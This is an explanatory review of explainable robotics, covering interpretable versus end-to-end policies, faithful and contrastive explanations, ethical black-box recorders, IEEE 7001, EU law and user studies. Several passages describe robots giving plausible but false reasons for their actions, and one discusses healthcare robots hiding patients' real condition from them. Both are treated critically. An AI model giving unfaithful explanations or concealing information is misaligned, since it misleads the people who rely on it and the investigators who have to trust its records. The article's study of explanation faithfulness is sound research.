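# Explainable AI for robots and autonomous systems: goals, users and the performance trade-off

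## What does it mean for a robot to explain itself?

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots and other autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars, can explain what they are doing and why in terms people understand. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field with roots in the 1970s, when researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. Doctors could question MYCIN about its advice, and its reasons could be traced to rules that people had written. Many of today's robots instead choose their actions with a neural network. OpenVLA, an open-source robot model from 2024, has seven billion numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why it chose an action by reading them.

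In *Explainable robotics in human-robot interactions*, Setchi, Banitalebi Dehkordi and Khan (2020) proposed explainable robotics as a research area of its own, using the care of elderly people with dementia as their example. They argued that what a robot has to explain depends on how much it decides on its own, the situation and who is asking.

### From sensing to acting

A robot repeatedly takes readings from cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors, chooses an action and carries it out. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes robots by how they choose their actions. A deliberative robot keeps an internal model of its surroundings and searches for a series of actions that leads to its goal. A reactive robot has no such model and responds directly to what it senses. Hybrid robots plan ahead but keep some fast reactions.

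A robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it senses. If $s$ is the sensed situation and $a$ is the action, a policy $\pi$ is a function with $\pi(s) = a$, or one that assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action. This definition doesn't specify the function's internal structure, and engineers build such functions in two main ways.

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared one of each on the same tabletop tasks. The paper's own system, also called TiPToP, consists of separate modules. The perception module takes one stereo picture, estimates depth, labels the objects and turns an instruction such as "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" into a formal goal that specifies which packet goes on which tray. A task planner then lists sequences of actions that would reach the goal, and a motion planner searches for the grasps and collision-free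 paths needed to carry them out. In the cracker task, a soda can blocks one packet, so every sequence that grabs the packet directly fails, and the planner settles on a longer one that moves the can first. Finally, a controller drives the joints along the planned path. A person can inspect what each module passes to the next, such as a label, a goal or a path.

Its rival was an *end-to-end* system, a single network trained as a whole to turn sensor readings into motor commands. It was a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. This one runs at 15 steps a second and outputs joint-speed commands in batches of 15. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a vision encoder, a language-model backbone and an action decoder as the parts of a VLA. But training adjusts these parts jointly, and they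 pass each other long lists of unlabelled numbers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute the rise of VLAs to the brittleness of the older modular pipelines, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that VLAs work better across different surroundings and robot bodies. But Shen and colleagues say it is difficult to trace an end-to-end policy's failures to their sources. In a separate series of 173 trials, they traced each of TiPToP's 55 failures to a module: 31 to grasping, 13 to errors in reconstructing object shapes, 6 to the model that identifies objects and 5 to the planner.

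TiPToP also succeeded more often in the comparison, in 98 of 165 trials against the VLA's 55, though the VLA did slightly better on the simplest tasks. The comparison covered only one pair of systems, and TiPToP's own developers did some of the testing. A modular robot is also readable only where its modules connect, because modules such as TiPToP's depth estimator and object labeller are themselves neural networks.

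Some systems combine the two designs. Xu and colleagues describe hierarchical systems in which a vision-language model writes out sub-tasks and a second network turns each one into movement. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) surveys "dual systems" with separate visual and action networks. It is therefore often more useful to ask which parts of a robot's control loop produce something a person can read than to ask which design the robot uses.

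### One stop in a doorway

An invented example helps distinguish the main terms. A care-home robot taking lunch to room 12 stops at the open door with its front wheels on the threshold. A nurse is standing in the corridor, and a winter coat on the door handle narrows the opening to 71 cm.

Suppose the robot's policy is a short decision tree. The robot stops if anything is moving within a metre. Otherwise it measures the gap and drives on only if the gap is at least 75 cm. This is an *interpretable policy*, one that a person can read and follow. Given the tree and the sensor readings, the nurse could work out on paper that the robot would stop. How easily a person can do this is called simulatability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists other readable forms, including sets of rules, equations and short programs. Reading the tree doesn't show whether the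 sensor readings are correct. If a faulty scanner reports 71 cm for a 90 cm gap, the robot will stop.

Now suppose that a neural network drives the robot straight from camera images, so there is no line about gaps to read. An engineer can still run a second program that greys out one patch of the image at a time and records which patches, when hidden, change the network's output from "stop" to "drive". Greying out the coat changes the output, so the program highlights the coat. This highlight is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that a separate method produces it after the system is built, without changing the policy.

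Another post-hoc method is *distillation*, which trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. Of the papers on interpretable policies that Saulières collected, 54 learned a readable policy directly and 34 made a readable imitation of an opaque one. If the tree replaces the network, the robot has an interpretable policy, but if the network keeps controlling the robot, the tree is only an explanation of the network and may be wrong.

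Suppose next that the robot has a loudspeaker and a language model, and says it stopped to let the nurse pass. This explanation is plausible but false, because the robot would have stopped even if she hadn't been there. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the behaviour. The explanation alone won't show whether it is faithful, but changing the scene might. An experimenter could send the nurse away and leave the coat, then bring her back and take the coat down. If the robot moves only after the second change, the coat made it stop.

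Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply this test to automated driving. A fallen tree blocks the lane, and the driving model writes that the next lane is clear and changes into it. If the written reasons are faithful, the car should keep straight on once the researchers edit the tree out of the picture. The engineer's highlighted coat deserves the same suspicion as the announcement, because grey squares may never have appeared in the network's training data, so the network's reaction to one may not reveal much about coats.

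The nurse, meanwhile, asks why the robot stopped. She probably has an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on which. If she expected the robot to drive in, the answer is that the gap is too narrow. If she expected it to go round by the terrace, the answer is that its map marks the terrace door as locked. Both answers are true, but neither would help with the other question. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this and not that?" by naming the difference that decided the matter. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed template for such questions on a home-assistance robot. Filled in for the doorway, it reads: the robot stopped because the gap was 71 cm; had the gap been 75 cm, it would have driven in. The second half is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened under changed conditions. The nurse can also use it to work out that she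 should move the coat.

The explanations so far are *local* because they concern a single stop. A *global* explanation describes how the robot behaves in general: it stops at any opening under 75 cm and for anything that moves within a metre. The nurse waiting for lunch wants a local explanation, while the manager deciding which corridors the robot can serve wants a global one. The decision tree supplies both. The greyed-out patches supply only local explanations, so someone would still have to work out the general pattern from many such pictures.

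### How a robot differs from a loan scorer

Much of XAI was developed for classifiers, such as programs that score loan applications. Such a program turns one set of figures into one score, and everyone involved knows what question it is answering. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, argue that robots pose a different problem. In their example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user first asks, "What are you doing now?", a question that rarely arises with a loan scorer. The user then asks how a warm drink will get cold (the robot will add ice) and why the robot chose the pantry (the user's brother drank the cold one that morning).

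The trip to the pantry makes sense only as one step among several. Robots make decisions in sequence, and each decision changes the situation for the next. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the policy is trained to maximise the total reward over a whole run of actions. An explanation that only highlights the part of the image that mattered at one instant leaves out the purpose of the action. Sakai and Nagai note that, for a policy learned without a model of the environment, the only purpose available to cite is maximising total reward, which is true of every action the policy takes.

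Robots also have *goals and beliefs*, at least in an engineering sense. A planning robot stores a goal (lunch in room 12) and facts that it treats as true (the terrace door is locked), and either may be out of date. An end-to-end network may store neither in readable form, but people assume it has them anyway. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Agents and Robots* that users tend to credit robots with mental states, and that when a robot gives no explanation they make one up, which sometimes puts their safety at risk. They call explanation for such systems "goal-driven", as opposed to the "data-driven" explanation of a classifier's output.

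A robot also acts in real time on physical things. A bank can explain a refusal by letter a week later, but the robot on the threshold is blocking the door now, and if it had hit the nurse, a later explanation would have been more useful to an investigator than to her. The time available for explanation varies a lot. Sakai and Nagai contrast disaster response, where a team may have no time for explanations, with the household, where there is usually enough.

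Some of the people a robot affects are *bystanders*, who never chose to deal with it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, studied bystanders on the street and stress that they have no obligation to a robot and share no task with it. The researchers describe a delivery robot that hesitated at a crime scene in September 2022 and then drove past the police tape, confusing onlookers who had neither a manual nor an account with the operator.

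Finally, a robot can *communicate by moving*. It can point, slow down or turn towards something. Engineers can also shape its path so that an observer infers its goal early, which is called legible motion. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found ten that used movement to explain and twelve that used text on a screen. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) points out that most robots don't have a screen to show text on.

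### Words that overlap

The vocabulary of the field is a mess. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes that authors often use "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. Those who do separate them draw the lines in different places:

| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues | honest, relevant information in a form that suits the recipient | the part of transparency that non-experts can use | no separate role |
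| Mazzola and colleagues | the general term for being understandable to people | communicating the reasons for decisions | showing the inner workings of the AI model |
| *Joint Action Language Modelling* | what the robot does and how | what, how and also why | no separate role |

The first row comes from a draft standard for autonomous systems that Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe in *IEEE P7001*. Under its definitions, source code that only a safety certifier can follow makes a system more transparent but no more explainable. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, would classify the same code under interpretability. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) treats a robot as transparent but not fully explainable if it shows what it is doing and leaves people to infer why.

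The term "post-hoc" has a similar problem. Saulières uses it for any explanation produced after the learning phase. Anjomshoae and colleagues use it for explanations that need not trace the reasoning behind the decision, which nearly makes unfaithfulness part of the definition.

Defining these terms narrowly avoids most of the confusion. *Explainability* is a system's ability to give people information they can use to work out how or why it acts, which is roughly Wallkötter and colleagues' definition. An *interpretable* policy is one that a person can read directly. *Post-hoc* describes where an explanation comes from, not whether it is faithful. *Transparency* is safe to use only with a particular author's or standard's definition.

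### The early research

Anjomshoae and colleagues also reviewed the field in 2019. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, all from 2008 to 2018, in which a robot or software agent explicitly communicated an explanation of its behaviour. Trust and transparency were the most common motives for providing explanations. Yet 32% of the papers contained no evaluation, and many of the user studies in the rest used fairly simple scenarios. A considerable share were conceptual, and 22 did not describe how their system generated its explanations.

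Only 16% of the 62 papers tailored the explanation to the person receiving it, although many researchers already considered explanations for non-experts necessary. The sample also included papers on video-game characters and recommender systems, so fewer than 62 provided evidence on physical robots.

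## What are explanations of robots supposed to achieve?

Several people might want to know why the care-home robot stopped at room 12, each for a different purpose. The nurse wants to get lunch delivered, and the engineer wants to know whether the scanner is faulty. If the robot had hit someone, an investigator would want to know what it sensed and decided beforehand. An explanation that helps the nurse may be useless to the investigator, so we need to know what goal an explanation is meant to meet and how to tell whether it has met it.

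### Six goals

The most basic goal is to help residents, staff and bystanders *predict* what the robot will do. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) counts a robot as more predictable if it gives cues that help users anticipate its next actions and states. Winfield and colleagues imagine a resident asking a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and using the answers to build a mental model of the robot's knowledge, goals and abilities. An explanation achieves this goal if people who heard it predict the robot's behaviour in new situations better than people who didn't. A nurse who has understood the 75 cm rule will expect the robot to stop at a 72 cm gap and to drive through an 80 cm one if nothing is moving nearby.

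*Calibrated trust* is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. It protects users from relying on a bad robot and from ignoring a good one. In *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) point out that newcomers' trust depends on their attitude to technology and on the reputation of the institutions behind the robot, so it can be very high or very low regardless of how well the robot performs. Papagni and Koeszegi want robots to begin by explaining their purpose and what they can and cannot do.

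Testing whether trust is calibrated takes at least two numbers. Let $A_r$ be the share of a robot's right suggestions that people accept, and $A_w$ the share of its wrong ones. An explanation that helps people tell the two apart widens the gap $A_r - A_w$. Suppose people accept 60% of both kinds, and an explanation raises both figures to 90%. Trust rises by half, but the gap stays at zero. If most of the suggestions are wrong, the explanation leaves people worse off.

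A third goal is *better joint performance*, meaning that the person and the robot finish their shared task faster or with fewer mistakes. A fair test compares them with a similar team that gets no explanations, and includes the time spent listening to explanations. Even an accurate explanation can fail to improve performance if the robot gives it while a nurse is lifting a patient.

Engineers need explanations for *finding and repairing faults*. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) says that transparency helps developers find problems such as biases, errors and unintended behaviours. An explanation succeeds if the engineer finds the true cause sooner and the repair works. The breakdown of TiPToP's failures by module is this kind of explanation, though it would mean little to a user waiting for the robot to bring crackers.

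People affected by a decision may want to *accept or contest* it. Suppose the robot refuses to take a resident into the garden and says her care plan lists her as likely to fall outdoors. She can now dispute that entry with whoever wrote the plan. The explanation succeeds if people with good grounds for objecting can get the decision changed and the others can see why it stands. But the explanation has to be faithful to how the robot decided. If the care plan had nothing to do with the refusal, correcting it won't get the resident into the garden. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) reports the criticism that post-hoc explanation algorithms merely provide rationalisations.

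The last goal is *establishing responsibility after an accident*. The technical standard IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), cites the needs of insurers, regulators and courts as reasons to find out who is responsible. Success means investigators can reconstruct what happened and tell a design fault from poor maintenance or misuse. The robot has to keep records for this, but it doesn't have to talk to anyone.

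### Where the goals conflict

Sakai and Nagai note that explanations can also persuade and distract. A company that wants people to accept its robot may be happy with persuasion. But an explanation that persuades people to trust an unreliable robot leaves them with more trust than its reliability justifies. In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) see a particular problem in social robots that run on foundation models (large networks trained on vast and varied data), where developers now add generic justifications to behaviour that comes from opaque models.

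Papagni and Koeszegi argue that explanations should aim to be plausible, a goal that seems to make this worse. They say that no explanation is perfect, because every explanation simplifies the real decision process, and that people looking for causes seek plausible stories more than true ones. Plausibility also requires the listener's agreement, and people are unlikely to agree with something they haven't understood.

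This works reasonably well for their example of a library robot that recommends books, where the robot can cite the customer's past requests and the customer can judge the result, but it works badly for the robot in the doorway. A nurse who believed the robot had stopped to let her pass would step aside, and the robot would stay where it was. Plausibility helps people take in an explanation, but the explanation must also be faithful to support prediction, repair, contestation and accountability.

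The *amount of detail* causes another conflict. Sakai and Nagai argue that if a robot explained all its actions, it would give users far more information than they could take in. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which too much information eroded trust. An engineer may need every motor reading from the last minute, while a visitor in the corridor only needs to know whether to step aside. Designers can avoid much of this conflict by giving the visitor a light signal and the engineer a log.

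Openness is harder to reconcile with privacy. A camera recording from room 12 would help an accident investigator, but it would also show the resident in bed. Winfield and colleagues add that openness can also conflict with security, because keeping a system's workings secret is often a first line of defence against attackers.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed giving robots the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder in *The case for an ethical black box*. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one.

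The draft specifies three types of record:

- One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details.
- One record serves as an index to the stored data.
- A long series of records describes the robot's operation. They can include the position demanded of each motor and the position it reached, sensor readings, sound, camera frames, commands and the robot's replies.

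Every record includes a date, a time and a checksum (a number that helps reveal corrupted data). Storing both the demanded and the actual motor positions lets an investigator tell a bad decision from a motor that failed to carry out a good one.

An operating record can also hold a numbered decision and the reason for it. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left to avoid something on its right and stores decision 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". But the decision field is optional, and a recorded decision may have no reason attached. If the lunch robot uses a decision tree, it can easily record that it stopped because the gap was 71 cm and the minimum was 75 cm. An end-to-end network provides no such reason. A second program could write one, but the log would contain a post-hoc explanation alongside the sensor data, and an investigator might trust both equally.

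The suggested timing is also coarse. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres between readings, so the recorder could miss most of a collision. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. With room for 1,000 records, one every two seconds, the recorder covers about 33 minutes. If staff keep using the robot after a fall and report it the next morning, the records of the fall will have been overwritten.

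Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also includes a proposal to use the stored data to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" However, a robot that read its own recorder would break the one-way rule, as acknowledged in a footnote.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommended that the recorder include the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", which does its ethical reasoning, and called for a single mandatory standard for driverless cars. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the developers had built and tested recorders for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. This shows that the recorder can be built, but not that it would settle who was responsible for a serious accident.

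### IEEE 7001 applied to the lunch robot

IEEE 7001 covers more than accidents and sets transparency requirements for five groups of people, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5. The table outlines the levels that Winfield and colleagues and Schor and colleagues describe, with a possible choice for the lunch robot.

| Group | What the levels require | Possible choice for the lunch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1: information on how the robot behaves; 2: interactive training material; 3: an explanation of its latest action on request; 4: answers to "what would you do if...?"; 5: continuous explanation adapted to the user | 1, 3 and 4: staff get a manual and can ask about the doorway or about a fall |
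| Public and bystanders | 1: the robot is recognisable as a machine; 2: people can see where its sensors are and find out what data it stores | 2: visitors never agreed to be filmed |
| Safety certifiers | 2: a description of the system and how its maker validated it; 3: a simulation or other high-level model | 3: a certifier can try out hundreds of doorways |
| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of the surroundings; 2: a log of sensors, commands and motors; 3: decisions as well, in a standard format; 4: reasons for decisions; 5: tools for viewing the log | 4: the log shows the stop and the 71 cm gap |
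| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management; 2: an ethical risk assessment; 3: ethical governance; 4: full audit trails | 2: the assessment covers residents who trust the robot too much |

Each investigator level includes all the levels below it, but the user levels are not cumulative, so a designer can skip the interactive training and still provide answers to questions. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing levels based on an ethical risk assessment. In their example, an invented hospital vacuum cleaner needs only user levels 1 and 2 because it has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. Users would need more explanation from a robot that carries hot food to frail people.

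The choice of policy also matters, because with an end-to-end network, user levels 3 and 4 and investigator level 4 depend on explanation methods that may not be faithful. The manual, warning lights and motor log are still feasible. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, so an invented reason shouldn't count, although it is harder to check whether an explanation is faithful than whether the robot can give one.

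A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual could qualify. A claim of compliance is therefore of little use unless it includes the level reached for each group and the justification for going no higher.

Schor and colleagues tested the user levels on designers in late 2021, surveying 40 people and interviewing 22 of them. They used a draft that barely differed from the final text on these points. Of the 36 who answered, 30 thought it important to design for transparency and 23 thought it difficult. But only four of the 22 interviewees found the level they were shown appropriate without conditions, and over half thought the levels they discussed gave too little information to implement. The interviews suggest that a designer who accepts the goal may still not know what to build. However, they used credit scoring and content moderation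 as examples, so they don't show what robot builders would think of the same levels.

### What the law requires

A duty to *log* requires a machine to keep records, a duty to *disclose* requires someone to hand over general information, such as a manual, and a duty to *explain* requires someone to give the reason for a particular action. Meeting the first two duties does not necessarily give anyone that reason. As of December 2026, European law contains all three duties, but many of the provisions do not apply yet.

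Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it properly. The maker must also supply instructions that explain the system's capabilities, its limits and how to read its logs. This is mainly a duty to disclose information, and it helps the care home more than the resident.

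Article 86 creates a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Affected people who consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, such as employment and education, except critical infrastructure. A resident might use it if a public authority relied on such a system to refuse her care benefits, but not to find out why a robot stopped at her door.

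The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which include Article 13, so that article does not bind anyone yet. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the classification rules in section 1, so it probably cannot be used before December 2027. Since August 2026, however, new systems that converse with people have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

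For most robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation will matter more than the AI Act, because the 2026 changes remove machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a safety component, a term whose amended definition excludes functions meant only for convenience or user assistance. The requirements would probably apply to the lunch robot's collision avoidance but not to its small talk.

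The Machinery Regulation, which was due to apply from January 2027 when the EU adopted it, contains two relevant duties for machines with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour. Makers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and to keep that data for a year, so that authorities can check conformity. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". The second duty is close to a duty to explain, but it concerns operators such as the nurse and does not give an injured visitor a right to the log.

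The rules for automated cars are mostly about logging. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to store time-stamped events, such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or being overridden. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars to store the position and time when control passes between driver and system. Such records can establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they don't have to include the software's reasons. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* similarly criticizes the simple event recorders in driverless cars because their data showed what went wrong but not why.

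### The case for robots that don't explain

Some roboticists think the field asks for too much explanation. At *Explainable Robotics*, a workshop at the 2023 ICRA robotics conference, Trovato, Weng and Du argued that some social robots are better off not explaining themselves to users. They compared such robots to video-game characters, which players enjoy more when they can't see the calculations behind them. The makers of the strategy game *Civilization V* hid the numbers that determined how rival leaders felt about the player, so that diplomacy would seem less mechanical, though later updates revealed some of them again. On this view, a social robot also depends on people's willingness to treat it as having purposes of its own, and revealing too much of how it works weakens that willingness.

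They also give examples from robotics. In preliminary experiments for a project on virtual coaches for people aged 65 to 75, revealing information about the sensors and software seemed to risk making the system less acceptable. They argue that the credibility of a religious robot, their most extreme example, depends on concealing the machine. They accept that safety comes first and that developers need to understand what they build.

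The argument applies to *prediction* only where surprises are harmless. Players enjoy an unpredictable opponent, but a frail person sharing a corridor with an unpredictable robot probably won't. Trovato and colleagues themselves accept that people who have to move around a robot need transparency about its actions. If a robot behaves regularly enough, people can sometimes learn to predict its actions without explanations.

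It does worse on *calibrated trust*. The evidence from the coaching project is about acceptance, and people may accept a robot less because they have learned something important about it. For example, someone who learns that a robot coach monitors her all day has good reason to hesitate. Encouraging her to think the robot has intentions it may not have is also a poor way to teach her when to rely on it.

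The argument is stronger on *joint performance*. Older users can struggle with a lot of new information, and a robot that only keeps someone company may share no task with them that explanations could improve. But overload is a reason to give shorter explanations, or to wait until the person asks for one.

There is little disagreement about *repair*, since developers would still see what users don't. The same could be true of *responsibility after an accident*, because a companion robot could withhold its reasons in conversation and still save them in a black-box recorder for investigators.

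The argument fails when the goal is *contesting a decision*. Trovato and colleagues discuss healthcare robots that might hide patients' real condition from them to keep them confident that they can manage for themselves. A patient who doesn't know that she is getting worse cannot question the treatment based on that fact, and a log that only investigators can read won't help her.

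## What do people want to ask a robot, and when?

Most research on explainable robots concentrates on "why" questions, but people who watch a robot do housework ask more about other things, such as what it put in the salad or whether it can wash the dishes too. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people online.

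Each participant watched four or five videos and read two written scenarios, from a pool of 15 videos and seven texts. The videos lasted 35 seconds on average and came from public demonstrations of robots folding laundry, packing a lunchbox or feeding a cat. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, with an occasional failure such as a broken plate. Participants then wrote questions that they thought the robot should be able to answer, and rated the importance of its being able to do so from 1 to 5. They were told to write questions that would make the robot explain itself, not general ones such as questions about the weather.

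One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and chose the same category for 79% of them.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
| Self-assessment | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
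| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How the robot knew | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
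| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

The low share for "why" questions is partly due to how the researchers defined the categories. Someone who asks how the robot picked the lunchbox items is also asking for the reasons behind a decision. Adding the questions about how the robot knew and how it decided to the "why" questions brings the share to 21.6%, about the same as for execution details. Of the "why" questions, 28% named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" For the rest, a robot that gives contrastive explanations would have to guess the alternative, for example from the other fruit on the table.

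People's questions also depended on what they had already seen. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about the texts but only 16% of those about the videos, which already showed them. Similarly, a nurse who comes back to find the lunches delivered may ask more about how the robot did it than a nurse who walked beside it.

### Common questions and important ones

Participants seldom asked about potential issues, but they rated these questions the most important, at 4.01 out of 5. The category covers hypothetical difficulties and how the robot makes sure it does a task correctly. "Why" questions ranked second to last at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. These averages come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in ratings between participants and between scenarios.

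The gap may exist because people mostly ask about what is in front of them, while the most important answers concern things that could go wrong. It matters little if an owner doesn't know how long the robot took to tidy a room, but a resident who wrongly assumes that the care robot would call for help if she fell could be badly hurt.

The top and bottom categories differ by only 0.48 points, though, which is less than the standard deviation of participants' personal baselines (0.58). No category averaged below 3.5, which is unsurprising because participants were rating questions they had just thought of themselves. The ratings can help a designer decide what to build first, but they are a poor reason to leave out "why" questions.

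Participants with more robot experience asked a different mix of questions. The 76 who rated their experience at 3 or less on a seven-point scale devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the surroundings. For the 24 with more experience, the figures were 15.7% and 3.1%. The more experienced group devoted a larger share to potential issues (4.6 percentage points more) and to how the robot made decisions (3.5 points more). Few of them were experts, though, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. An engineer looking for a faulty scanner would probably ask very different questions.

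The design has other limits. Nobody lived or worked with the robots, and each participant saw a given robot do a given task only once. After a month with a robot, an owner may stop asking what it can do and start asking why it did something differently today. Participants also had to write questions whether or not they had any, so the dataset doesn't show how often people would ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), which studied users of software, describes a "hypothetical bias" in open questions of this kind, because people have to imagine what they might have wanted to know. The paper also warns that when people are instead offered a particular explanation and asked if they want it, they tend to say yes because there seems to be no downside.

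### When people want an explanation

In an earlier study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), some of the same researchers showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in different situations and asked what each robot should do next. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, list the six options: apologise, explain why it acted that way, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help or carry on without comment. Participants rated each option from 1 to 5.

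The videos covered seven types of situation:

- *success*, such as bringing the tea that the user asked for
- *error*, such as knocking a box off the table while trying to grasp it
- *inability*, such as failing to reach crisps on a high shelf
- *suboptimal behaviour*, such as grasping an object with slow, unnecessary movements
- *norm violation*, such as driving between two people in conversation, who have to step back
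- *uncertainty*, for example about a location or a path
- *unforeseen circumstances*, such as finding an out-of-order sign on a door

Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. The other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. People often gave only 1 to 3 points to a robot that simply described what was happening or what it would do next, which suggests they weren't accepting every offer of information. *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) lists four videos of successes but only two of each other type of situation, so a different pair of errors or norm violations might have produced somewhat different ratings.

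This finding is compatible with the low importance of "why" questions in the 2025 dataset if people want reasons mainly when something goes wrong or looks odd. The demonstration videos in that dataset mostly show robots succeeding, and success is the one situation in which the 2024 participants had little use for reasons.

Earlier evidence points the same way. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, expecting some of these movements to convey what was wrong. But participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

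A robot can also explain a failure before it happens. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared robots that explain a problem after it has stopped them with robots that predict the problem and explain it in advance. People rated the advance explanations as more timely and easier to understand. If the lunch robot could measure the gap from the far end of the corridor, it could mention the coat while the nurse was still near the door.

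### Surprise in the kitchen

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested whether surprise predicts people's desire for an explanation. In one scenario, a user asks a robot to move the used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first and opens it. The 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, and each answered questions about at least three of six such kitchen scenarios. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

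Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Someone with an even chance of wanting an explanation would have a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis used 120 answers from only 33 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Every scenario contained an action the researchers thought people would find unexpected, so the study didn't cover routine work.

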